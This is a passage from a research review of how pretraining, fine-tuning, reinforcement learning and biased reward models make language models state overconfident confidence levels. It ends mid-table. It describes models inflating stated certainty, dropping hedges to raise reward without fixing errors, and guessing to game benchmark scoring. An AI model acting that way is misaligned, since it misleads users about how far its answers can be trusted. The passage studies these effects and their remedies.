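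The P(True) method allows a fairer comparison, because the experimenters applied it to the same four options as the stated percentages. The base models' average ECE was 0.10 on P(True) and 0.39 on percentages. So even in this comparison, a base model can have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities while the percentages it states are poorly calibrated. The average on P(True) was 0.27 after tuning and 0.29 in the chat format. With a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", the average was 0.34 for the base models, 0.45 after tuning and 0.50 in the chat format, much like the averages for percentages.

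Low ECE on P(True) wasn't always a sign of knowledge, though. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of only 0.02, but its Brier score of 0.188 was no better than it would get by giving every option 25%.

### What a base model's percentage is worth

An ECE of 0.39 doesn't show that base models are overconfident before any reward model is involved, because a model that ignored the request altogether would have a similar error.

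A model that gave every option a random probability between 0% and 100% would have an ECE of 0.31. This is the average distance between a random probability and 25%, since a quarter of the options are right whatever probability they get. Its Brier score would be 0.33. The six base models average an ECE of 0.39 and a Brier score of 0.34, so as a group they do about as well as random numbers. Always answering 25% would give a Brier score of 0.19, and only Llama 3.1 70B beats that.

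This makes it hard to say that the base models are overconfident in any interesting sense. They are trained to continue documents, and when a document asks for a confidence level and leaves a blank, the number they fill in may have little to do with the answer.

The tuned models were overconfident on balance, which can be inferred from the size of their ECE even though ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Because only a quarter of the options are right, underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25 to the ECE. The tuned models' average ECE of 0.61 in the chat format must therefore include at least 0.36 of overconfidence. Even if underconfidence contributed the full 0.25, the models' probabilities would still be 11 points too high on average. The base models' average ECE of 0.39 must include at least 0.14 of overconfidence, but underconfidence could in principle outweigh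 it.

Llama 3.1 70B is probably the most useful case, since its base version evidently could follow the request. Its ECE on stated percentages is 0.17 for the base version, 0.21 after tuning and 0.41 in the chat format. Most of the final error therefore arises after pretraining, but the chat format adds five times as much as tuning does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute the format's effect to ownership bias, a tendency to be more confident in an answer presented as the model's own. This is only one model, though, and the format affected others very differently. For example, it lowered the error of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.14.

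How the experimenters read the percentages also matters. They computed the probability of each reply from 0% to 100%, both with the question and in a neutral prompt without it, and took the reply whose probability the question raised by the largest factor. This corrects for a bias towards short replies, but it can pick a number that the model would seldom write if it answered freely. If "95%" has a probability of 0.10 with or without the question, and "40%" has 0.02 with the question and 0.005 without it, the procedure picks 40%, although the model would write 95% five times as often.

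A habit of writing 95% about everything would therefore mostly not show up in these results. If the imitation explanation is right, we would expect a base model to have that habit, so the figures for base models are weak evidence for or against imitation. Researchers could put a few worked examples in the prompt to help a base model follow the request, and then let it write freely, but it might copy its numbers from the examples.

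### Why text prediction calibrates some probabilities

It isn't obvious why a base model should be calibrated at all, since nobody trains it to judge its own answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. To test it, they have a model answer a question 50 times, group the answers by meaning rather than wording, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

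The argument starts from the loss that text prediction minimizes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the text that actually came next. Take all the questions on which a model puts a probability c on its favorite answer, and suppose that this answer is right with frequency a. If we simplify to two possible answers, the average loss is

−a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

and it is lowest when c = a. With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, it is 0.696. Lowering c to 0.6 brings it down to 0.673. A miscalibrated model thus leaves an easy improvement unused: whenever it is 70% confident, it could shift some probability away from its favorite answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. They then assume, with partial proofs, that training finds such improvements when they are easy to learn.

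They are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed. A model can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but not for a long calculation, where the answer depends on the intermediate steps. So the theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly but may not be when they reason step by step.

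In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, from half a billion parameters to about 70 billion. The more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 attempts. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

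Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence, but their argument suggests why it might be calibrated differently. Models trained on text learn to predict what the writer wrote next. When that is the right answer to a question, a model that is calibrated about the text is also calibrated about the facts. After the words "my confidence is", though, the next text is whatever number the writer chose. Suppose people who write "90%" are right 70% of the time. A perfectly trained base model would write "90%" as often as they do, so it would be calibrated as a predictor of text but 20 points overconfident about the facts.

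Calibrated token probabilities in base models are therefore no evidence against the imitation explanation of *stated* overconfidence, because the same training could produce both. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a similar failure on questions about common misconceptions, where the training text is often wrong.

### What each step of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as text prediction, but reinforcement learning doesn't, and the difference matters even if the reward has nothing to do with tone. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, and on questions of this kind the first is right 60% of the time. If it gives the first answer with probability p, and earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is

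0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Suppose a model gives the likelier answer with probability p, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The expected reward keeps rising until p = 1, whereas the loss for text prediction is lowest at p = 0.6. Training on the reward therefore makes the model's token probabilities approach certainty, even though its answer is still right only 60% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that developers often use on problems with checkable answers. Each update can move the model only a little, but many updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. It trains the model to widen the difference between chosen and rejected answers relative to the starting model, without tying the resulting probabilities to how often an answer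 is right.

The experiments mostly find worse calibration after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral 7B models: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that version after further training with DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Xie and colleagues further trained an already tuned Qwen3 4B on the same data using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable.

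The second result makes supervised fine-tuning look somewhat better than it is. The training data included the seven benchmark tasks used in the test and questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the model could learn how often it was right on those tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat examples doesn't provide that information. The effects of supervised fine-tuning also seem to depend on which confidence score is used. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task made average token probability much better at ranking good answers above bad ones (from 0.06 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance), but made another confidence score worse (from 0.09 to −0.24).

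Reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence without human raters. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that models become excessively confident in wrong answers when the reward comes only from checking solutions. They argue that the goals of raising accuracy and reducing calibration error conflict during training.

ECE can improve while a model's confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports on an OLMo 2 model, already tuned to follow instructions, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On questions that require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 16% to 62% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38. A model that is 62% accurate and always 100% certain would also have an ECE of 0.38, so the drop doesn't show that the model learned to express doubt. AUROC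 fell from 0.55 to 0.51, which left the model's confidence almost useless for finding mistakes.

These results can all occur without a reward model that prefers a confident tone. If a model's token probabilities become overconfident after post-training, something in post-training is the cause. But this is only weak evidence for the reward-bias explanation, though people often infer it from such comparisons, because that explanation is about what models say rather than their token probabilities.

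Post-training also changes when in an answer a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one tuned Qwen2.5 7B model on the same mathematics problems and measured how concentrated their token probabilities were. Just before the original model began to reason, this measure predicted which problems it would solve with an AUROC of 0.59. The AUROC was 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 for a version that learned from a larger model's token-by-token corrections of its own attempts. After reinforcement learning it was 0.32, which means that this version's probabilities tended to be more concentrated on problems it would fail. Over complete solutions, however, the reinforcement-learned version had the most useful confidence. Its accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% when only the most confident tenth of its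 solutions were put to a vote. Researchers who measure confidence at only one point could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same training, depending on which point they choose.

There is much less stage-by-stage evidence on stated confidence, and it partly conflicts with the evidence on token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning leaves token probabilities fairly well calibrated in the Mistral comparison, but Leng and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 8B already gave very high confidence scores for its answers before PPO. These results could both hold if fine-tuning teaches the model to write the high numbers or confident phrases found in its examples, and reinforcement learning then sharpens the probabilities behind its answers. The fine-tuned Llama may instead have inherited its high scores from its base model.

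Evidence from inside the network hints that post-training preserves at least some of a base model's internal signal of uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a pattern of activity in base models that tracks confidence, and shows that adding or subtracting it in the tuned versions still changes their stated confidence. The overconfidence may therefore arise when the model turns that signal into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) locates components that inflate stated confidence in tuned models, but leaves it to later work to check whether they exist before fine-tuning, appear during it, or grow only with preference training.

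## Do reward models and human raters prefer confident answers

Researchers can test whether a reward model prefers confident answers by having it score two versions of the same answer that differ only in how confident they sound. This test is more direct than comparing a language model before and after post-training. Post-training changes many things at once, so that comparison can't show that a reward for sounding sure made the difference.

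### The same answer with a high or a low number

Leng and colleagues did this with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores to the answers, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. They compared rewards in four conditions.

| Answers compared | What a good reward model should prefer | What the reward models preferred |
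|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected, without scores | Chosen | Chosen, in most cases |
| Chosen with a low score, rejected with a high score | Chosen | Rejected, much more often than before |
| The same chosen answer with a high or a low score | High | High |
| The same rejected answer with a high or a low score | Low, if the answer is wrong | High |

Every reward model tested tended to favor answers with high confidence scores, though some did so much more than others. The tendency was weaker when the scores were attached without the instruction.

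The last row matters most, since a good reward model should also prefer high confidence in a good answer. But a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected answer sensibly recommends washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing. Preferring a confidence of 8 over a 2 would be reasonable for that answer. Leng and colleagues knew of this problem in mathematics, where both answers in a pair often reach the same solution, and they dropped such pairs from the data they later used for retraining. The test would be cleaner if it used only answers known to be false. It also records only which version scored higher, so a tiny difference in reward counts as much as a large one.

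Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this preference directly, because the usual preference data contain few confidence scores. The reward models may have learned to give doubtful wording lower rewards and then done the same with low confidence scores. Or they may have kept an association from the pretraining text, where 9 out of 10 is usually a good rating.

One of the models, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, has no separate reward model. The reward that DPO implies for an answer y to a prompt x is

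r(x, y) = β × log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where π is the probability after training, π₀ is the probability before it, and β is a constant. When two responses differ only in the final score, the answer itself cancels out:

r(high) − r(low) = β × log( odds of high over low after training / the same odds before training )

If the implied reward is higher for the high score, DPO has made high scores more likely relative to low ones. For this model, the test therefore measures a change in behavior as well as a preference. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the same model's confidence moved to the top of the scale after DPO.

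### Plain statements beat emphatic ones

Zhou and colleagues tested confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score responses to questions about capital cities, worded with 30 common phrases such as "I think it's". The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) and −1.86 for hedges.

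The reward therefore doesn't simply rise with how confident an answer sounds. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people openings of this kind, they were willing to rely on 86% of the plain statements, 89% of those with strengtheners and 10% of those with hedges. These readers took plain statements to be about as confident as those with strengtheners, but the reward model scored the plain ones more than three points higher.

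*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model, based on Qwen3-32B, that can score an answer as it unfolds. When the question was the capital of Italy, the model gave "Rome" a higher final score than "It is Rome". The longer answer's score fell during "It is" and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. This is a single question, but it suggests that a reward model could penalize a confident preface just for adding unnecessary words. It also suggests caution about scores for openings that haven't yet reached the answer.

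If reward models penalize expressions of doubt, that would explain the results of both probes, which seem to conflict. Leng and colleagues found a preference for high confidence scores, but they compared high scores only with low ones, not with answers that had no score. The other study found no preference for emphasis, but in the comparison closest to Leng and colleagues' test, the reward model preferred answers with strengtheners to answers with hedges.

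A penalty on hedging would also affect models differently depending on what users ask. In ordinary conversation, a model can avoid expressing doubt by not stating its confidence. If a user asks for a percentage, the model has to give one, and only a high number avoids expressing doubt. Training with a reward model that penalizes hedging could therefore inflate percentages even if the reward model doesn't reward emphasis.

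### Small preferences and large rewards

Zhou and colleagues also looked at the preference data used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones.

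Plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9%, and strengthened ones beat hedged ones by 8%. On a single scale, plain texts should then beat hedged ones by about 17%, but they did so by only 9%. Chance or other differences between the texts probably explain part of the result.

The preferences are also far weaker than the differences in reward. Under the usual training loss, a reward model's predicted chance that people will choose one answer over another is σ(difference in reward). The gap of 5.88 between plain statements and hedges predicts that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. If "9% less often" means nine percentage points, they actually chose it about 54.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of

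log(0.545 / 0.455) = 0.18

Other differences between the texts, such as accuracy and length, could hide a stronger preference against hedges. But if these differences are random and normally distributed, their standard deviation would have to be about 50 points of reward for a 5.88-point gap between plain statements and hedges to produce only a 54.5% preference. A spread that large is hard to believe when the gap itself is so small.

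The large gap may have more to do with the test. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model on complete answers. When the answer was wrong, the model scored the plain version higher than the hedged one about two-thirds of the time, far less than 99.7%.

Even a gap of 0.18 could have a large effect on a language model, however. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum,

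new odds of plain over hedged = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Leng and colleagues started with β = 0.05 when they trained Mistral 7B. A reward gap of 0.18 would then multiply the odds of a confident answer by exp(3.6), or about 37, so a model that initially hedged half its answers would end up hedging fewer than 3% of them. Real training usually stops well before the optimum, and hedging may affect the reward more in other ways, but a slight preference among raters could still have a large effect on the model.

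### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

Fein and colleagues tested four newer reward models alongside the OpenAssistant one, using questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer had a plain version, "The answer is X", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should rank right plain answers highest, followed by right hedged answers, wrong hedged answers and wrong plain answers.

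The first two columns of figures below show averages over the four question sets. The last shows how much the reward model's accuracy drops when the right answer contains a hedge.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34 | 40 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 | 28 | 30.6 |
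| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 | 53 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 | 52 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 | 46 | 27.1 |

The bias persists in newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard reward-model leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, yet it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. The OpenAssistant model loses less accuracy mainly because its accuracy on these tasks is already near chance.

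A bias against extra words can't easily explain drops this large. In another test, Fein and colleagues padded correct arithmetic solutions with about 300 extra words, which lowered the four newer models' accuracy by 7 to 25 points. Here, seven extra words lowered it by 23 to 31 points. But seven words are a large addition to a very short answer, so an equally long phrase expressing certainty would be a better control.

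Fein and colleagues could remove most of the bias without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over plain ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed the part of each answer's activity h that lies along that direction:

new h = h − (p · h) p

After this change, hedging lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The models also preferred the plain version more often when they had identified the right answer than when they hadn't. They evidently had some information about whether an answer was right, but their bias against hedges had mostly overridden it.

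The evidence on explicit confidence levels is less direct. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether reward models preferred higher levels on questions where they could identify the right answer. The correlation ranged from 0.00 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A good reward model should have a high correlation, but a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that a model favors "high", because one that always preferred "low" would also have a low correlation.

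These five reward models each have at most about 8 billion parameters, so they are no larger than those in the 2024 studies. The results may not carry over to the much larger systems that leading developers can afford.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use ordinary language models to grade answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five of them on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge used a reference answer to decide whether the answer it was grading was correct. Most judges penalized hedges the most, but answers with phrases that express certainty also lost some credit.

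When judging one set of correct answers, Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of them in plain form, 90% with strengtheners and 48% with hedges. For GPT-4o the figures were 93%, 91% and 74%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, accepting 86.5% of the plain answers and 88.5% of the hedged ones. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", so a judge could reasonably doubt whether what followed was meant as an answer.

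The judges also compared pairs of responses to instructions. When the right response was hedged and the wrong one was not, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 47%, and GPT-4o's from 93% to 88%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 59% of comparisons, but in only 23% after the experimenters added hedges to the stronger model's responses.

Larger judges were generally less affected, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may well do better. But if developers use biased judges in place of human raters, a reward model could learn to penalize hedges even if no person dislikes them.

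### What raters hold against a hedge

Human raters might reject hedged answers because they dislike hedging, or because hedged answers are more often wrong. The second reason has good support. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers.

Imagine a rater who cares only about accuracy, can always tell which answers are right, and flips a coin when both are right or both are wrong. If the two answers' errors are independent, the rater chooses the unhedged one with probability

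½ + (0.598 − 0.360) / 2 = 0.62

That preference is stronger than the roughly 54.5% in Zhou and colleagues' data, even though this rater doesn't dislike hedges. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because models hedge more on hard questions, but raters compare two answers to the same question. Much of the preference data also concerns summaries and advice rather than factual questions. Even so, the pattern could arise without raters disliking hedges.

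Accuracy doesn't explain why raters slightly preferred plain texts to texts with strengtheners, which are phrases such as "I am confident". *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped two models' answers by their wording. Answers with strengtheners were right 80% of the time for a Qwen model and 71% for a Llama model, compared with 59% and 61% for answers without such wording. A rater who cared only about accuracy should therefore have favored strengtheners, at least with models like these.

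When people can't check an answer, they treat hedges as a sign that it may be wrong. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI partner's mistaken contributions 59% of the time without hedges and 34% of the time with them. Hedging also lowered people's ratings of the mistaken contributions' correctness by 17 points. Correctness ratings also fell when the AI hedged contributions that were right.

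Hedges seem to stop counting against an answer when people have an answer key. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* had nine people grade answers with the reference answer in front of them, three for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, and 87.0% for answers with hedges. The test was small and covered only grading, so people choosing the better of two correct answers might still pick the plainer one. But together the two experiments suggest that people mark down hedged answers mostly because they take hedges as signs of error.

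A reward model can become biased against hedging even if its raters are this sensible. Hedges predict errors in ordinary answers, so a reward model that can't check the facts predicts the raters' judgments better if it scores hedged answers lower. But during reinforcement learning, the language model can raise its score by removing the hedge without fixing the error. Giving raters reliable answer keys might help, because they would have less reason to reject a correct answer for being hedged.

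### From a biased score to an overconfident model

These tests show that many reward models would push a language model away from expressing doubt, but not that this pressure caused the overconfidence users see. Fein and colleagues didn't examine what language models learn from the biases they found, and they note that the starting model, the training algorithm and how it samples answers may also matter.

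Reinforcement learning can only favor confident answers over doubtful ones if the model writes both. If every answer in a batch ends with "9 out of 10", a bonus for high numbers raises all their rewards equally, so it doesn't push the model toward higher confidence. The bonus also has no effect on prompts that don't lead the model to state its confidence. Both limits may explain why stated confidence barely rose when Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with an ordinary reward model. The model's stated confidence was already near the top of the scale, and their standard training prompts didn't include a request for a confidence score. To find out how much the reward model's bias toward high confidence contributes, one would have to train the same model with and without that bias.

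## Changing the reward and watching confidence move

Retraining gives the strongest evidence on the cause of overconfidence. If two copies of a model get the same training except for the reward, and one ends up clearly more confident, the reward probably caused the difference. Leng and colleagues came close to this experiment by training a model separately with a reward model that prefers high confidence scores and with two corrected rewards. Other researchers have dropped the reward model and rewarded only correct answers, or have rewarded accurate probabilities.

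### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues call their remedies PPO-M and PPO-C, after PPO.

PPO-M corrects the reward model. The experimenters took a trained reward model and pairs of answers that differed clearly in quality. They attached a random high score and a random low score to each answer, then trained the reward model further with

loss = −log σ( R(good, high) − R(good, low) ) − log σ( R(bad, low) − R(bad, high) ), averaged over the pairs

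where R(good, high) is the reward for the better answer with a high confidence score, and so on. If the reward model favors the high score by 2 points on both answers, the loss is 0.13 + 2.13 = 2.26. If it favors the high score on the good answer and the low score on the bad one, the loss drops to 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.26. The loss never compares a good answer with a bad one, so it gives the reward model no reason to change its ranking of answers.

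PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. It removes the confidence score from the response, has the reward model score the rest, and then computes

reward = r + w × (r − Δ) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Δ is a running average that stands for the quality of a typical answer. After each batch, Δ becomes 0.1 times the batch's average score plus 0.9 times its old value.

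Suppose Δ is 0.4 and the latest batch averages 1.4. The new Δ is 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5. An answer that scores 1.5 with a confidence of 9 out of 10 then earns

1.5 + 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) × (0.9 − 0.5) = 2.3

With a confidence of 2 out of 10, the same answer earns only 0.9. An answer that scores −0.5 instead earns more with the lower confidence, getting 0.1 at a confidence of 2 and −1.3 at a confidence of 9.

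PPO-C doesn't reward calibration, though. With w = 2, the formula simplifies to Δ + 2s × (r − Δ), which is linear in s, so the best policy is to state 10 when the answer's expected reward is above average and 0 otherwise. Even-money bets in a debate have the same flaw. PPO-M also teaches only whether to raise or lower confidence. Neither method uses an answer key, so an answer counts as good if the reward model or the preference data favor it, whether or not it is true.

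### What the corrected rewards did

Leng and colleagues used PPO to train four versions of a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. The first was trained on ordinary prompts. The other three used the same 20,480 prompts, but with a request for a confidence score added to a quarter of the single-turn ones. One of these three kept the original, biased reward model, one used PPO-M, and one used PPO-C.

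The table gives results for direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning. The figures are averages over six question sets, except in the column for SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Accuracy plus ECE is again the estimate of average confidence, and it can be too high but not too low.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE on SciQ | Accuracy plus ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5 | 0.426 | 0.093 | 94.1 | 0.55 |
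| PPO, ordinary prompts | 54.1 | 0.411 | 0.068 | 95.2 | 0.55 |
| PPO, confidence prompts | 53.8 | 0.459 | 0.096 | 99.7 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4 | 0.375 | 0.027 | 91.9 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6 | 0.334 | 0.032 | 86.9 | 0.54 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on SciQ from 0.093 to 0.068, even though its reward model was biased, because accuracy rose by more than confidence.

With the same reward model and confidence prompts, the ECE on SciQ was 0.096. Accuracy and ECE added up to 100% on SciQ, arithmetic and an object-counting task. On arithmetic and object counting, the AUROC was also 0.50, as we would expect if the model gave 10 out of 10 every time.

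So the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores had a large effect on stated confidence only when the model wrote scores during training. Training on the confidence prompts can't explain the rise by itself, because PPO-M used the same prompts and its confidence fell. The two versions trained on those prompts differ only in the reward model, and their average confidence differs by about 8 points. This is the most direct evidence that a biased reward can make a model state higher confidence.

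The effect is small compared with the gap of about 43 points before PPO. Average confidence was already about 94%, so the biased reward could raise it by at most about six points.

It also raised Mistral 7B's confidence much less, from an average of about 96% with ordinary prompts to 97% with confidence prompts on the same tests. The experimenters trained Mistral with a learning rate one-fifth as large and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limited how much the same bias could change it.

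PPO-M isn't a neutral comparison either, since it trains the reward model to prefer low confidence scores on bad answers. Some of the 8-point difference may come from this new pressure rather than from removing the old bias. Setting w to 0 in PPO-C would give a neutral version, in which the confidence score has no effect on the reward, but the main results don't include one.

Both remedies left AUROC about where it was before PPO, which suggests that they made the models less confident on average without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The corrected rewards didn't make the models less useful in conversation. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat, PPO-M scored 8.05 and ordinary PPO 8.00.

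Preference training can apparently lower confidence as well as raise it, depending on the pairs. Leng and colleagues gave a Mistral 7B model already trained with DPO more of the same training, using the pairs they had collected for PPO-M without the confidence scores. Its average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.325, while accuracy rose by less than a point, so stated confidence must have fallen. Adding the two confidence terms from PPO-M's loss lowered the ECE to 0.264 and raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. More than half of the total improvement in ECE therefore came from ordinary preference training.

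### A reward that ignores confidence

Developers train many reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without a reward model. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which doesn't contain c. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 whether it states 5% or 100%. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out, nothing in this reward discourages a confident error. Nothing in it encourages one either, so any change in stated confidence has to be a side effect of the training.

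*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests this starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which had no preference training. The main task was to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The experimenters removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. They also tested the models on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets (%) | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
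|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model was already very overconfident. Accuracy plus ECE is about 93% in both settings. Its Brier score on the main task was 0.53, worse than the 0.33 that random confidence would score. The base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested did about as well as random numbers. One likely reason for the difference is that this model wrote its confidence freely, whereas they used a scoring procedure that mostly cancels a habit of writing the same high number.

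Training on correctness then made the overconfidence worse on the other question sets. Accuracy there hardly changed, but accuracy plus ECE rose to about 100%. The model can't have learned to write higher numbers directly from the reward, because the training prompts didn't ask for a confidence. Perhaps it learned to reason to a firm conclusion, and the firm tone then led it to state high confidence.

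These results weaken the claim that a biased reward model is necessary for overconfidence. The model was overconfident before it was trained with any reward, and it became more so when trained with a reward that wasn't shaped by human preferences. Biased reward models could still be an indirect cause, however. The web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and if reward models made those chatbots overconfident, a base model could have learned overconfidence from that text.

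### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Its expected score is 64 if it guesses on those questions and 60 if it says "I don't know". If developers choose training methods that raise such scores, they will end up with models that guess.

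In an example from the paper, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Such guesses can arise even when the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in error-free training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. Post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual grading gives no credit for that answer.

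Benchmark grading is a third possible cause of overconfidence, besides raters' taste and the habits of people who write text. It explains why a model would guess a date, but not why it would attach 95% confidence to the guess, since a model loses nothing by adding "I'm 10% sure" if the grader reads only the answer. The argument is also about incentives, so it doesn't measure how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks.

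The usual way to discourage guessing is to deduct points for wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version of this penalty from later work by Kalai's group. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. It should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

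### Paying for accurate probabilities

The calibration reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right and a stated confidence c, the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as with any Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

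The average reward is highest when c = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The same reward comes out of the quiz with penalties. Imagine that a model takes the quiz at every threshold t at once, and answers wherever t is below its stated confidence c. If the quiz at threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

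∫ 2(1 − t) dt from 0 to c = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one costs ∫ 2t dt = c². These are the rewards above. Tan and colleagues prove that the rewards that encourage both honesty and effort are the ones that can be built in this way, apart from fixed bonuses.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this reward cut the ECE on the main task to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward, and accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, it also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC to 0.69. Some of the improvement carried over to the other question sets, where the ECE was 0.21, so the model learned more than the success rate on its training questions.

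In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared a range of rewards. Several are highest at the true probability but penalize errors in one direction less than errors in the other. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, with the rewards ordered by how much overconfidence they were expected to leave, from most to least.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Overconfidence gap (points) | AUROC |
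|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0 | +70.2 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only | 67.4 | +31.7 | 0.53 |
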